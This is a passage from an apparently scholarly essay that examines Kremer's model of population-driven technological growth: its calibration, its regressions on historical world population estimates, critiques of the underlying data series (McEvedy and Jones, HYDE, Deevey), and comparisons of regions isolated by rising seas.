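Long-run population data give only β, and many combinations of φ and ψ produce the same β. Kremer used the modern period to separate them, on a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas. In a steady state technology grows at a constant rate, so g·p^ψ·A^(φ−1) must be constant. The growth of p^ψ then has to match the growth of A^(1−φ). If population grows at a rate n, technology grows at

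ψ·n/(1−φ).

Kremer assumed that technology grew at 2% a year and population at 1% in the countries with high research productivity, which makes ψ = 2(1−φ). In the historical record β is about 1, which requires ψ − (1−φ)/3 = 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

At these values, when technology doubles, the same number of people improve it by 32% more each year in absolute terms but by 34% less in percentage terms. Doubling the number of people multiplies research output by 2.3.

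These results are sensitive to the inputs. If technology grows at 1% a year instead of 2%, the same two equations give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, which reverses the sign of φ. The results also assume that a constant share of the population does research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, much faster than population. If n is set to that figure and technology growth stays at 2%, φ is about −6.6 and ψ is about 3.5, which are hard to believe. A constant pair of exponents probably cannot describe both farmers who improved their tools as they worked and a modern research sector that grows faster than the population.

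### Acceleration without people

The last row of the table shows the rival model from the first section, in which technology speeds up independently of population. It is a serious alternative because, as Collins stresses, population rises to match technology wherever the technology comes from. For β to equal 1 when ψ is 0, φ must be (2−α)/(1−α), which is 4. Kremer rejected that value because technology's growth rate did not rise eightfold after the Second World War.

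He extended the argument to every φ above 1. With a constant population, the growth rate r of technology then rises by (φ−1)·r² a year, so it rises faster and faster. In the countries where modern growth began, income per person grew by about 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and by about 2% at the end. Further acceleration should have taken growth well past 3.5% in the twentieth century, but it never got that high. Starting from growth of 2% a year, technology would become infinite in 17 years if φ were 4, and in a century if φ were 1.5.

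This test cannot rule out values of φ only slightly above 1. With φ = 1.1 and a fixed population, growth would rise from 2% to just 2.5% over a hundred years. But population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, so if ψ is near 1, technology's growth rate should have more than tripled even at φ = 1. No such rise occurred, which implies that φ is well below 1, provided that the number of people affects research at all.

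The evidence counts against both Kremer's simple model and the rival model without people, but only Kremer's can be plausibly modified to fit it. With φ below 1, his model still produces the historical acceleration because population keeps growing. In the model without people, growth is at most exponential if φ is 1 and slows down if φ is below 1. That model fits the evidence only if φ was about 4 for most of history and recently dropped below 1. Kremer thought this implausible, since modern science is more systematic than the tinkering that preceded it, and one discovery should now lead to another more readily than before.

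This is a good argument against rival equations in which technology depends only on itself and on population, with constant exponents. It does not rule out a third factor that happened to improve over time, such as political institutions.

Given that φ is at most 1 and β is about 1, the formula for β implies that ψ is at least about 1, so the speed of technological change must have risen at least roughly in proportion to population.

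### A population that lags behind

In the model so far, population adjusts instantly to technology, which is a reasonable approximation when technology takes many millennia to double but a bad one when it takes decades. In the fuller version, population growth is a function of income, n(y). It is negative when people are starving, zero at an income of ȳ, positive above that, and highest at y*. Beyond y* it declines, because Kremer assumed that richer people have fewer children.

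Income now changes at the rate

(dy/dt)/y = (dA/dt)/A − (1−α)·n(y).

Better technology raises income per person, and more people lower it by crowding the land. Income per person stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

In the simple case where φ and ψ are both 1, keeping income constant requires population growth of 0.5% a year at one billion people, 1% at two billion and 1.5% at three billion. People have more surviving children only when income is higher, so the income level that can stay constant rises with population, and actual income drifts upward after it. Income and population growth therefore rise together in this phase, which is how the model accounts for the pattern that Kremer cited against Boserup.

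The drift ends when the required rate exceeds the highest rate that n(y) allows. Suppose that maximum is 2% a year, which the required rate reaches at four billion people. Beyond that, population can no longer keep up with technology, so income rises quickly. Once income passes y*, population growth starts to fall, which leaves more of each improvement to raise income and so lowers population growth further. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1% in 1968, when there were about 3.6 billion people. The example comes close to this, but the match is not independent confirmation, because the 0.5% comes from a population record that includes those decades.

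Kremer showed that the outcome does not depend on where the economy starts. If income is high for the size of the population, population grows quickly and income falls for a while. If people are too poor to replace themselves, population shrinks and income recovers. Either way, the economy reaches a phase in which population and income both rise, and it stays there until income reaches y*. Income cannot level off before that, because a growing population would include ever more researchers, and the technology they develop would raise income again.

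What happens afterwards depends on φ and on how many children very rich people have. If φ is 1 and population levels off, technology keeps growing at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, earlier population growth may keep speeding up technology growth for some time, but the rate eventually settles at ψ·n/(1−φ). Income per person then grows at [ψ/(1−φ) − (1−α)]·n. With Kremer's calibrated exponents, this is five thirds of the population growth rate, or 1.7% a year when n is 1%. If n falls to zero, growth in income per person gradually does too. If very rich people have too few children to replace themselves, population shrinks towards zero whatever the value of φ.

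The loop can thus slow itself down. More people speed up technology, faster technology raises income, and higher income ends the population growth that had kept technology accelerating. In this version, growth avoids the singularity without famine or von Foerster's "peoplo-stat".

### One mechanism or two

Whether this is still a single mechanism depends on the declining part of n(y). The rising part is Malthusian, and the loop needs it. Kremer took the declining part from studies of fertility, and it is unrelated to how people invent things or how technology feeds them. He offered several possible reasons for it: higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more earnings to spend time on children; parents choose to invest more in each child's education; and the flow of support between parents and children changes.

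The bend in n(y) changes the outcome completely. If n(y) kept rising with income, the same research equation would carry population and output towards a singularity until some other limit intervened. This is true even if, as a defender of the single mechanism could argue, population has to respond to income somehow and a curve that bends is just as much a part of the loop.

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) derived the curve from parents' choices. In its model, people divide their time between working and raising children, and they need a minimum amount of consumption to survive. When wages are very low, a raise makes the minimum easier to afford and leaves more time for children, so fertility rises. When wages are high, the minimum hardly matters. A raise then pushes fertility up because people can afford more of everything, including children, but also pushes it down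 because each hour with a child costs more in lost earnings.

A parameter of people's preferences, γ, determines which effect is stronger. Jones assumed that γ lies between 0 and 1, so the cost of time has the stronger effect and fertility falls. If γ were 1 or more, fertility would never fall, however rich people became.

The derivation makes the curve less arbitrary and shows that its falling part depends on an additional assumption about γ. One could accept everything about nonrival ideas and limited land and still believe that γ is above 1. The falling part of n(y) is therefore best counted as a second mechanism, which the loop triggers by raising income. The end of the acceleration is weak evidence for or against the loop, since fertility could have fallen because of schooling, contraception or changing customs even if population had never influenced technology.

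## 1993 to today: testing the loop on estimates of world population

Kremer's simple model predicts that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population. He tested this on his own series of world population estimates and found a close fit. Critics have since asked how much of that fit depends on the early estimates, and how far those estimates are based on evidence rather than guesswork.

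### The regressions of 1993

The series has 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, each running from one population estimate to the next. For each period, Kremer paired the starting population with the average yearly growth rate, then used regression to fit a straight line to the points. Under the simple model, the line should slope upwards and pass through zero, because without people there are no inventors.

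The slope was 0.524, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected the estimate, was only 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. The R² was 0.92, so differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

The first of the 37 periods lasts 700,000 years and the last only ten. The effects of wars and good harvests cancel out over a long period, so its average growth rate is more reliable than that of a single decade. Kremer therefore repeated the regression with more weight on longer periods. The slope barely changed, but R² fell to 0.62. He also dropped everything before 200 BC, and he tried other estimates of world population by the ecologist Edward Deevey, the economist Colin Clark and the demographer John Durand.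 He then ran separate regressions for Europe, China and India from 200 BC to 1975.

| Data | Periods | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full series, equal weights | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| Full series, longer periods weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| After 200 BC, equal weights | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| After 200 BC, longer periods weighted more | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
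| After 200 BC, evenly spaced periods | 11 | 1.11 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Deevey | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| Clark | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.82 |
| Durand | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 0.98 |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| China | 22 | 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| India | 22 | 4.08 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The model predicts the higher slope for evenly spaced periods. Those periods last about 200 years, and if population doubles in that time, it grows twice as fast at the end as at the start. The regression attributes all of this growth to the smaller starting population.

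The regional slopes are higher than the world slope because each region held only part of the world's population. Europe, China and India each held roughly a fifth to a third of it for most of the period. If growth in India depended on inventors everywhere, and India had a fifth of them, the slope on India's own population would be about five times the world slope. The regional regressions therefore cannot show that a region's own people drove its growth, but they do show that the upward slope is not an accident of adding the regions together.

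Two quantities that rise over time often correlate even if they are unrelated. Kremer answered that population and its growth rate rose at an increasing pace, which few variables do. The calendar year, which rises steadily, has almost no explanatory power. He conceded that a variable growing exponentially over the whole period could displace population as the explanation if it grew at certain rates, but he could think of few economic variables that had grown that way.

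Kremer also estimated the growth exponent β instead of fixing it at 1. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the sample ended in 1960 or 1980. He advised treating them with caution, because quite different exponents fitted the data almost equally well.

### How the line fits the early record

The regression line fits the modern period far better than the ancient one. If population had started at 4 million in 10,000 BC and grown by 0.524% a year per billion people, it would have reached only about 5 million by AD 1, compared with Kremer's figure of 170 million. In 4000 BC, when there were 7 million people, population was growing by 0.069% a year, nearly twenty times the rate given by the line.

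Errors like these hardly affect the regression, because it is fitted to growth rates and minimises absolute rather than relative errors. An error of 0.07 percentage points is large for 4000 BC but tiny next to the 2% growth of the 1960s. The high R² mostly reflects the eleven periods that begin in 1800 or later. One of Kremer's tests did suggest that growth before 200 BC was higher than the line predicts, which he thought might be due to the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance. Nielsen's reciprocal plots point the same way, since his earliest line was more than six times as steep as his medieval one.

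Deevey's estimates show that the early figures matter little to the result. His population for 4000 BC is 86.5 million, twelve times Kremer's. In his series, population grew quickly between 8000 and 4000 BC, then about a sixth as fast over the next four thousand years, although the second period began with sixteen times as many people as the first. Yet the slope from Deevey's data is 0.522, practically identical to Kremer's.

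### The centuries when the relation fails

Kremer ran the unweighted regression on the oldest data and then added one period at a time to see how early the relation would have been visible. By 4000 BC population had a statistically significant effect on growth, and the effect stayed significant until the Roman Empire began to decline in the second century. It was significant again in 1000 and 1100 and then lost significance for three periods. In the thirteenth century the Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 to 86 million, and in the fourteenth the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people. After 1500 the relation failed only once, between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and China lost 20 million people in the collapse of the Ming dynasty.

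Kremer answered that population was significant at every date after 4000 BC when he gave longer periods more weight. He argued that the ordinary threshold for significance is too strict for a variable like population, which accumulates its own past changes, and that under the more suitable Dickey–Fuller threshold the relation remained significant through every disaster. He added that anyone who searches enough subsamples of noisy data will find some in which a real relation disappears. He also pointed out that growth averaged over long periods did rise, from below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC to 0.037% from then until AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

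Growth rates averaged over long periods are weaker evidence for the loop than they seem. Growth was twice as fast in the period after AD 1 as in the period before it, but the later period began with about forty times as many people. The result also depends on the dates chosen, because growth was about twice as fast from 1000 BC to AD 1 as from AD 1 to 1500.

A direct comparison of population and growth gives weaker evidence still. Across the 18 periods between 10,000 BC and 1500, weighted equally, the correlation is only 0.09. Without the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries it rises to 0.49, and the slope is about 0.25, half of Kremer's. Leaving out those centuries makes the result somewhat too favourable, because it removes the worst centuries and keeps the best. At most, growth before 1500 tended to rise weakly with population, without the tight proportionality of the full sample.

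### How scholars arrived at the figures

Kremer's population figures before 10,000 BC come from Deevey, and those from 1920 onwards come mostly from the United Nations. Nearly all the figures in between come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and Richard Jones. After 200 BC the atlas adds up regional estimates based on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Before then it relies on archaeology and anthropology. Newberry points out that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the period before farming partly on the density of modern gorilla populations.

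In *Population and Technology*, a draft marked "very preliminary", Birchenall (2007) argued that Deevey's method builds acceleration into the result. Deevey assumed that the area people occupied had expanded continuously for a million years and that population density had also risen. Neither assumption is secure. Hunter-gatherer groups often die out, and others later resettle the land. Archaeologists also find population booms more easily than crashes. Evidence from recent hunter-gatherers suggests that density fell when people moved into temperate regions, because tropical forests and grasslands offer more food. Deevey later called his treatment "not very professional".

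The criticism is fair but too broad. If area and density both rise, population never falls, but its percentage growth rate rises only if one also assumes larger proportional jumps in later stages. In Kremer's main series, only the first three of the 37 periods start from Deevey's figures, so the criticism largely does not apply to the record since farming began.

The objections to McEvedy and Jones matter more. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how they reached their numbers. Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, found four overlapping methods:

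- They started from the first census and worked backwards. Demographers can do this well with good records of births and deaths, but few countries have such records before modern times.
- They preferred figures that implied a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages.
- They gave countries with no evidence the growth rates of countries they considered similar.
- They guessed how many people a type of economy could support.

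The estimates show clear signs of guesswork. Of the 82 countries with figures for both AD 1 and AD 1000, 35% have a population that exactly doubles between the two dates. Afghanistan's population is half of Iran's at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they still gave a figure for it.

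Even for England, one of the best-documented countries, the atlas does poorly. Guinnane compared it with the work of the historians Wrigley and Schofield, who reconstructed the population of England and Wales from records of births and deaths. They found that the population grew 0.5% a year between 1600 and 1650, declined slightly between 1650 and 1700, and grew 0.26% a year in the following half-century. McEvedy and Jones's atlas gives rates of 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.10% for the same periods. It shows no stagnation in the late seventeenth century and understates the recovery.

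### Birchenall's test

Birchenall went beyond the criticism of Deevey and fitted the solution of the general growth law directly to Kremer's series, with some additional data points, letting the exponent vary. He then repeated the fit on shorter periods within the same data. His exponent α is 1 + β, so the table shows his figures minus 1.

| Years in the sample | Data points | β | Standard error | Implied singularity |
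|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million BC to the late twentieth century | 56 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 2040 |
| 200 BC to the late twentieth century | 41 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 2039 |
| One million BC to 200 BC | 15 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1303 |
| One million BC to 1500 | 33 | −0.03 | 0.03 | never |

The samples that include the modern rise in population give nearly a simple hyperbola. The sample that stops in 1500 gives an exponent indistinguishable from zero, which is exponential growth. On the curve fitted up to 200 BC, the world would have reached its present population around the year 1000, while on the curve fitted up to 1500, it would have had fewer than a billion people in 2000. Birchenall also extended the sample step by step and found that the data fitted hyperbolic growth until 200 BC and then not again until after 1500. He concluded that the evidence for acceleration comes from the last five hundred years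 rather than from a steady long-run trend.

His last row needs the same caution as Kremer's regression. An exponential curve that passes through his estimate of 143 million in AD 1 and through 425 million in 1500 gives a population of only about 100,000 in 10,000 BC, a fortieth of Kremer's figure. A curve can miss the early estimates by this much and still have an R² of 0.98 because the early populations are small. The exponent of −0.03 therefore describes roughly the period from 1000 BC to 1500, and cannot show that the growth rate was constant over ten thousand years.

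Birchenall finds that population growth sped up after farming began, stalled for about 1,700 years, and then sped up again. The Black Death cannot explain the whole stall, because growth was already slow in the first centuries AD. A defender of the loop could blame bad luck or worse institutions, but then the loop alone would not explain the curve.

### Does error in the data favour the hypothesis?

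Kremer acknowledged that the estimates contain errors but argued that random errors bias the test against his hypothesis. Suppose the true population in 600 was 200 million and the compiler wrote down 180 million. Growth between 600 and 800 would then appear to be 0.10% a year instead of 0.05%. The error pairs a population that is too small with growth that is too fast, which makes a positive relation between population and growth look weaker than it is.

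Systematic errors would be more serious, such as a compiler filling gaps to suit a theory. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones had a different theory from his, in which population rises after a great invention such as farming and then levels off until the next. If they had filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that would also have favoured exponential growth over his model.

Guinnane's findings support part of this defence. McEvedy and Jones did favour constant growth, and nothing in their method suggests a hyperbola. But their errors are not random. They copied growth rates from one country to another, so a mistake in one place spreads to others instead of cancelling out. They also rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, to the nearest 5 million above 100 million. Guinnane mainly criticises studies that compare individual countries, and rounding does much less harm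 to a world total, but the copied growth rates and the preference for constant growth affect the total as well.

McEvedy and Jones's estimate for AD 1 shows how a preference for smooth growth can help the feedback hypothesis after all. They defended their low figure by arguing that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Other scholars had put the population of AD 1 much closer to that of AD 1000.

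| Estimate | AD 1 | AD 1000 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 265 million | 0.044% |
| HYDE | 232 million | 323 million | 0.033% |
| Clark (from AD 14) | 256 million | 280 million | 0.009% |
| Durand (midpoints of his ranges) | 300 million | 310 million | 0.003% |

By Durand's estimates, the world's population hardly grew for a thousand years, while by McEvedy and Jones's it grew by more than half. A thousand years without growth is a serious problem for a law that predicts a higher growth rate at 300 million people than at 100 million. In this case, assuming constant growth removed evidence against a single accelerating curve.

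The agreement among Kremer's four data sets is also weaker confirmation than it looks. McEvedy and Jones said that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction, and Newberry concluded that few, if any, of the published series are independent. Durand, who collected and graded other scholars' figures, gave most of Clark's the lowest grade, which he used for figures that rested on assumed growth rates. Of Clark's estimates for years before 1750, only those for China scored better than a C.

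### The HYDE series

Many researchers now take their figures from the History Database of the Global Environment, or HYDE, which maps population and farmland since 10,000 BC for studies of land use and climate. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes version 3.2, which uses United Nations data for 1950 onward. For earlier dates it relies largely on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison (who himself drew on McEvedy and Jones) and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, with additional figures for provinces and individual countries.

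HYDE puts world population at 19 million in 5000 BC, nearly four times Kremer's figure, and its total for AD 1 is over a third higher than his. These differences are larger than Newberry's description of HYDE suggests, which was that it is essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from its modern data and some regional additions.

Unlike the older series, HYDE includes uncertainty ranges. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues made them deliberately wide, often wider than the spread of published estimates. The range for AD 1 is 58 to 406 million people. The table below shows the growth rates these ranges imply. The lowest rate for each period uses the highest starting population and the lowest ending population, and the highest rate uses the reverse.

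| Period | Central estimate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 0.050% | 0.010% | 0.11% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.033% | −0.084% | 0.23% |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.087% | −0.035% | 0.21% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0.89% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.56% | 0.36% | 0.77% |

Both extremes are unlikely, since an error at one date probably comes with a similar error at the next. Still, the ranges between AD 1 and 1700 are too wide to show whether population grew or shrank over many centuries. The central estimates do not favour a growth rate proportional to population either. World population was 17 times larger in AD 1000 than in 5000 BC, but it grew less than twice as fast after AD 1000 as it did after 5000 BC.

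Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, combined published figures into a smoothed series of 206 estimates for the last twelve thousand years. They found two long stretches of steady exponential growth, with growth about 4.5 times as fast after roughly 5500 BC. Population then levelled off near 200 million for more than five centuries, and from about AD 500 it grew faster than exponentially. The plateau agrees with Birchenall's stall. The early exponential stretches are less informative, because a compiler who fills gaps with constant growth rates produces the same pattern.

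### Genes and radiocarbon dates

Genetic data offer a check that does not depend on old estimates. Mutations arise at random, and a large population both produces and keeps more of them than a small one. In the standard model that Birchenall uses, the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ is approximately

H = 2μN/(1 + 2μN),

where μ is the mutation rate per generation and N is the effective population, the number of people who would maintain that much variety if they mated at random. Diversity rises with N, and a population crash reduces it for many generations.

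Africans are genetically more diverse than people elsewhere. Birchenall cites an estimate that 73% of the effective human population before farming was in Africa, 18% in Europe and 9% in East Asia. Older populations, like larger ones, accumulate more diversity, so age and size are hard to separate. The effective population can also differ greatly from the actual number of people. The results are therefore better for comparing regions than for estimating world population.

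Newberry cites a 2011 genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, which found that population grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. In Kremer's series the difference is about fiftyfold. The two figures can both be right, because the geneticists compared growth during expansions, while Kremer's figure averages expansions and collapses over nearly 200,000 years. Hunter-gatherers could at times multiply fairly quickly and then lose the gains. Birchenall notes that genetic and archaeological evidence suggests large fluctuations. In Kremer's series, however, world population falls only once, after the Black Death.

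Archaeologists can also estimate population from the number of dated remains, assuming that more people leave more behind. But some materials decay faster than others, and people in different periods left different amounts per head. Newberry judged both archaeology and genetics too patchy to estimate world population over many millennia. Graveyards show a sharp rise in births after farming began, but a rise in deaths could have offset some of it.

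Radiocarbon dating measures the age of organic remains from the decay of a form of carbon. *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025), a release of version 3.5, uses radiocarbon data for new estimates of when and where farming began in Europe and Asia. For other regions, it relies on a survey of archaeologists. These dates improve the map of early farming, but they do not measure how many people lived there, so they do not provide an independent population series on which to repeat Kremer's regression.

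### Which parts of the record can bear a test

Average population growth jumped at the start of farming, even at the extremes of HYDE's ranges. If there were as many as 8.9 million people in 10,000 BC and as few as 58 million in AD 1, population grew by about 0.019% a year between those dates. Growth at that rate over the previous 100,000 years would have multiplied the population about 140 million times, so it would have had to start with less than one person. Average growth before farming must therefore have been slower. This is compatible with the loop, but also with a single great invention that did not depend on population size.

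The population estimates from the start of farming to about 1500 are good enough to show a rise from millions to hundreds of millions, but too imprecise to test whether growth was proportional to population. A growth rate depends on the difference between two estimates, and when each may be wrong by half or more, the difference can have the wrong sign. An exponent fitted to these estimates therefore mostly reflects the methods used to compile them. The long stall after 200 BC is the one feature that appears in nearly all the series, and it counts against a smooth curve.

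Population estimates are much more reliable after 1700. In HYDE's ranges, the slowest possible growth in the nineteenth century, 0.36% a year, is faster than the fastest possible growth between AD 1 and 1700. The acceleration up to the 1960s is therefore well established, and it provides nearly all the statistical strength of Kremer's regression. But it is a single episode of less than three centuries in which farming, industry, medicine and trade all changed at once, and any of these changes could produce the same correlation.

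Kremer himself found a hint that something besides population changed around 1800. When he tested for a break in the relation at that date, he found none with data up to 1980, but he did find one with data up to 1960. He thought it plausible that people had become more inventive around then, or that a group of related inventions had arrived together. Either explanation adds a separate cause to the loop, just when the population record becomes good enough to test it.

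## 1993 to today: testing the loop on regions cut off from one another

World population is a single series, so anything that changed along with it could explain its growth. Kremer conceded that historical events might explain it by speeding up technology in some periods and slowing it in others, but he saw no reason to prefer that explanation when a simple model fitted the data. Populations that developed separately offer a better test, because the largest should have advanced fastest if people make ideas, while size should make no difference if technology improves by itself.

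Such populations are hard to find because ideas spread. Kremer needed regions that began with similar technology and then had almost no contact for thousands of years.

### Rising seas as a natural experiment

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, the polar ice melted and the rising sea flooded the land bridges that people had used to reach new territory. This nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies near Tasmania and covers only about 680 square kilometres. Kremer compared the five regions as they were in 1500, just after Columbus's voyage had restored contact across the Atlantic.

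The larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Old World ranked first. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer relied for Tasmania on *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (1993), in which the geographer Jared Diamond described what long isolation does to a society. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

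Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if technology had nothing to do with land area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance falls to 1 in 120. These odds are evidence only against coincidence, because any cause that is stronger on larger landmasses would produce the same ranking.

### The prediction for population density

The model also makes a numerical prediction. It follows from the straight-line fall of 1/N under simple hyperbolic growth, with the yearly fall, the growth coefficient, written here as c. Multiplying 1/N by a region's land area T gives the land available per person:

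T/N = T/N₀ − c·T·t.

Kremer assumed that all regions started with the same population density. His figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, spread over about 130 million square kilometres, gives each person 32.5 square kilometres. From then on, land per person shrinks by c·T a year, so it shrinks fastest in the largest region, which has the most inventors.

He then chose c so that the Old World would reach its actual density of 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, after 11,500 years. This requires a c of 0.0335, so each billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to yearly growth. The same c determines the other regions' densities. The Americas have 46% of the Old World's land, so land per person there falls by 14.8 square kilometres instead of 32.3. That leaves 17.7 square kilometres per person, or 0.056 people per square kilometre.

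| Region | Land (million km²) | Population, c. 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice of c) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly gives similar results for Australia and Tasmania, although Australia has over a hundred times as much land, and puts the Old World far above both. But its success with Australia and Tasmania is weak evidence for the model, because it predicts almost no change there in 11,500 years, as would any theory in which hunter-gatherer numbers stay roughly constant.

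For the Americas, the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density. Kremer used McEvedy and Jones's population estimate, which is at the low end of the published range. The demographer Biraben estimated that 42 million people lived in the Americas in 1500, or 1.1 per square kilometre, nearly twenty times the prediction. A larger American population would leave the ranking of the regions unchanged but increase the model's error.

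The growth coefficient is a second problem because it is about six times Kremer's regression estimate of 0.524 percentage points per billion. With the regression estimate, the Old World's density would have risen only from 0.031 to 0.036 by 1500. With the larger coefficient, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. World population grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. No constant coefficient fits both the long rise to 1500 and the growth rate at that date.

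Kremer suggested several reasons for the gaps. The population in 10,000 BC may have been 10 million rather than 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps be treated as a separate region, since little technology crossed the Sahara. With both changes, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. If the starting population is 10 million and the whole world counts as one region, the coefficient falls to 0.85 percentage points, still well above the regression estimate. He also acknowledged that the simple research equation might be wrong. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that the Americas would fit if φ, the effect of existing technology on further discovery, were above 1 and ψ, the effect of the number of people, were below 1, but those values conflict with the modern record.

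### Crops, animals and the shape of continents

Birchenall objected that the regions differed in more than size, drawing on Diamond's argument that Eurasia had better plants and animals for farming. It had more than 30 species of large-seeded wild grass, compared with five in Central America, four in sub-Saharan Africa and two in South America. Eurasia also had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, while the Americas had the llama. Because Eurasia stretches from east to west, crops could spread a long way without leaving the climate that suited them. In the Americas they had to move north or south, and Mexican maize reached what is now the United States only around AD 900.

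Australia had even fewer useful species. In *Jared Diamond Talk*, Diamond notes that no native Australian animal, and only one native plant, the macadamia nut, has proved suitable for domestication. Eurasia, the Americas and Australia therefore rank the same way by useful species as by land area. Three cases are too few to tell whether population or the number of useful species explains their order of development.

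New Guinea fits the explanation by size poorly. It has about a tenth of Australia's area, yet it may have developed farming independently. Australians never took up farming, even though, as Birchenall points out, they traded with New Guinea.

Tasmania is the best evidence against the geographic explanation. Its population was smaller than mainland Australia's and had simpler tools. Neither population farmed, so crops and livestock cannot explain the difference in tools. Tasmania also had better land, since more than half of the mainland is desert, with less than 30 centimetres of rain a year.

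However, isolated societies also can't borrow technology, and Diamond argues that nearly all societies get most of their technology from outside. Kremer cited ancient Britain as further support for his model. The sea separated Britain from Europe around 5500 BC, and it fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. But Britain had far fewer people than the continent both when it fell behind and when it caught up, while its contact with the continent changed.

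A defender of the loop can fairly reply that contact matters because it increases the number of people whose ideas reach a place, but then the comparison tests size and contact together. Diamond also thinks the number of separate societies matters, because when one society abandons a useful practice, its neighbours may keep it and pass it back. A single isolated group of 4,000 people could therefore do worse than 4,000 people in several groups that compete and trade.

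### Sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas

To hold geography roughly constant, Birchenall compared the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa instead of the whole Old World. Both regions stretch north to south across the equator, had few species that could be domesticated, and began farming at about the same time. He left out North America, which had little contact with the south. His figures below come from several compilers, and the population estimates for both regions are very uncertain.

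| | Sub-Saharan Africa | South and Central America |
|---|---|---|
| Land (million km²) | 25 | 20 |
| Start of farming (years ago) | 4,000 | 4,500–4,750 |
| Population, 400 BC (Biraben) | 7 million | 7 million |
| Population, 1500 (Biraben) | 78 million | 39 million |
| Population, 1500 (McEvedy and Jones) | 38 million | 13 million |
| Cities over 20,000 people, 800 | 5 | 10 |
| Cities over 20,000 people, 1500 | 24 | 16 |
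| The same, without cities under strong outside influence | 8 | 16 |

The loop implies that Africa should have been ahead of the Americas by 1500, because its population grew faster and it was never as isolated. Birchenall concluded that it was not ahead. The Americas had large states, and their people built most of their cities without help from elsewhere.

This conclusion depends heavily on how one counts cities. Sub-Saharan Africa had more cities of over 20,000 people than South and Central America from 1200 onwards, and in 1500 each region had six of over 40,000. The Americas come out ahead in 1500 only if one leaves out African cities in areas under Muslim influence, along the middle Nile and in Ethiopia. Yet those areas had access to other people's ideas, which should help a region if the loop is right.

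Kremer's model uses population as the measure of technology. By Biraben's figures, Africa's population grew about elevenfold between 400 BC and 1500, compared with less than sixfold in South and Central America. Birchenall attributes Africa's growth mainly to the spread of farming by Bantu-speaking peoples, a technology that fed more people. His comparison shows that cities did not increase in proportion to population, but Kremer's model does not predict that they would.

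Birchenall also looked at the period before farming, when, according to the genetic evidence, most of the effective human population lived in Africa. Farming began about 10,000 years ago in the Near East and 8,500 years ago in southern China, but only 4,000 years ago south of the Sahara, so the region with the most people started last. However, Africa also had few plants and animals to domesticate, as Birchenall stressed when he matched it with the Americas. His objection to Kremer's test therefore applies equally to his own comparison of Africa with Eurasia.

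Birchenall's alternative explanation is leapfrogging. Africans led in stone tools, but people in Asia were the first to farm. Industry then began in Europe, where nobody had invented farming independently. He argues that success with an old technology locks a society into it, so the next breakthrough comes from a place that is behind. This would explain why the technological lead moves between regions, but it rests on three cases picked with hindsight, and he has no separate measure of which societies were locked in.

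### What better technology did to density and income

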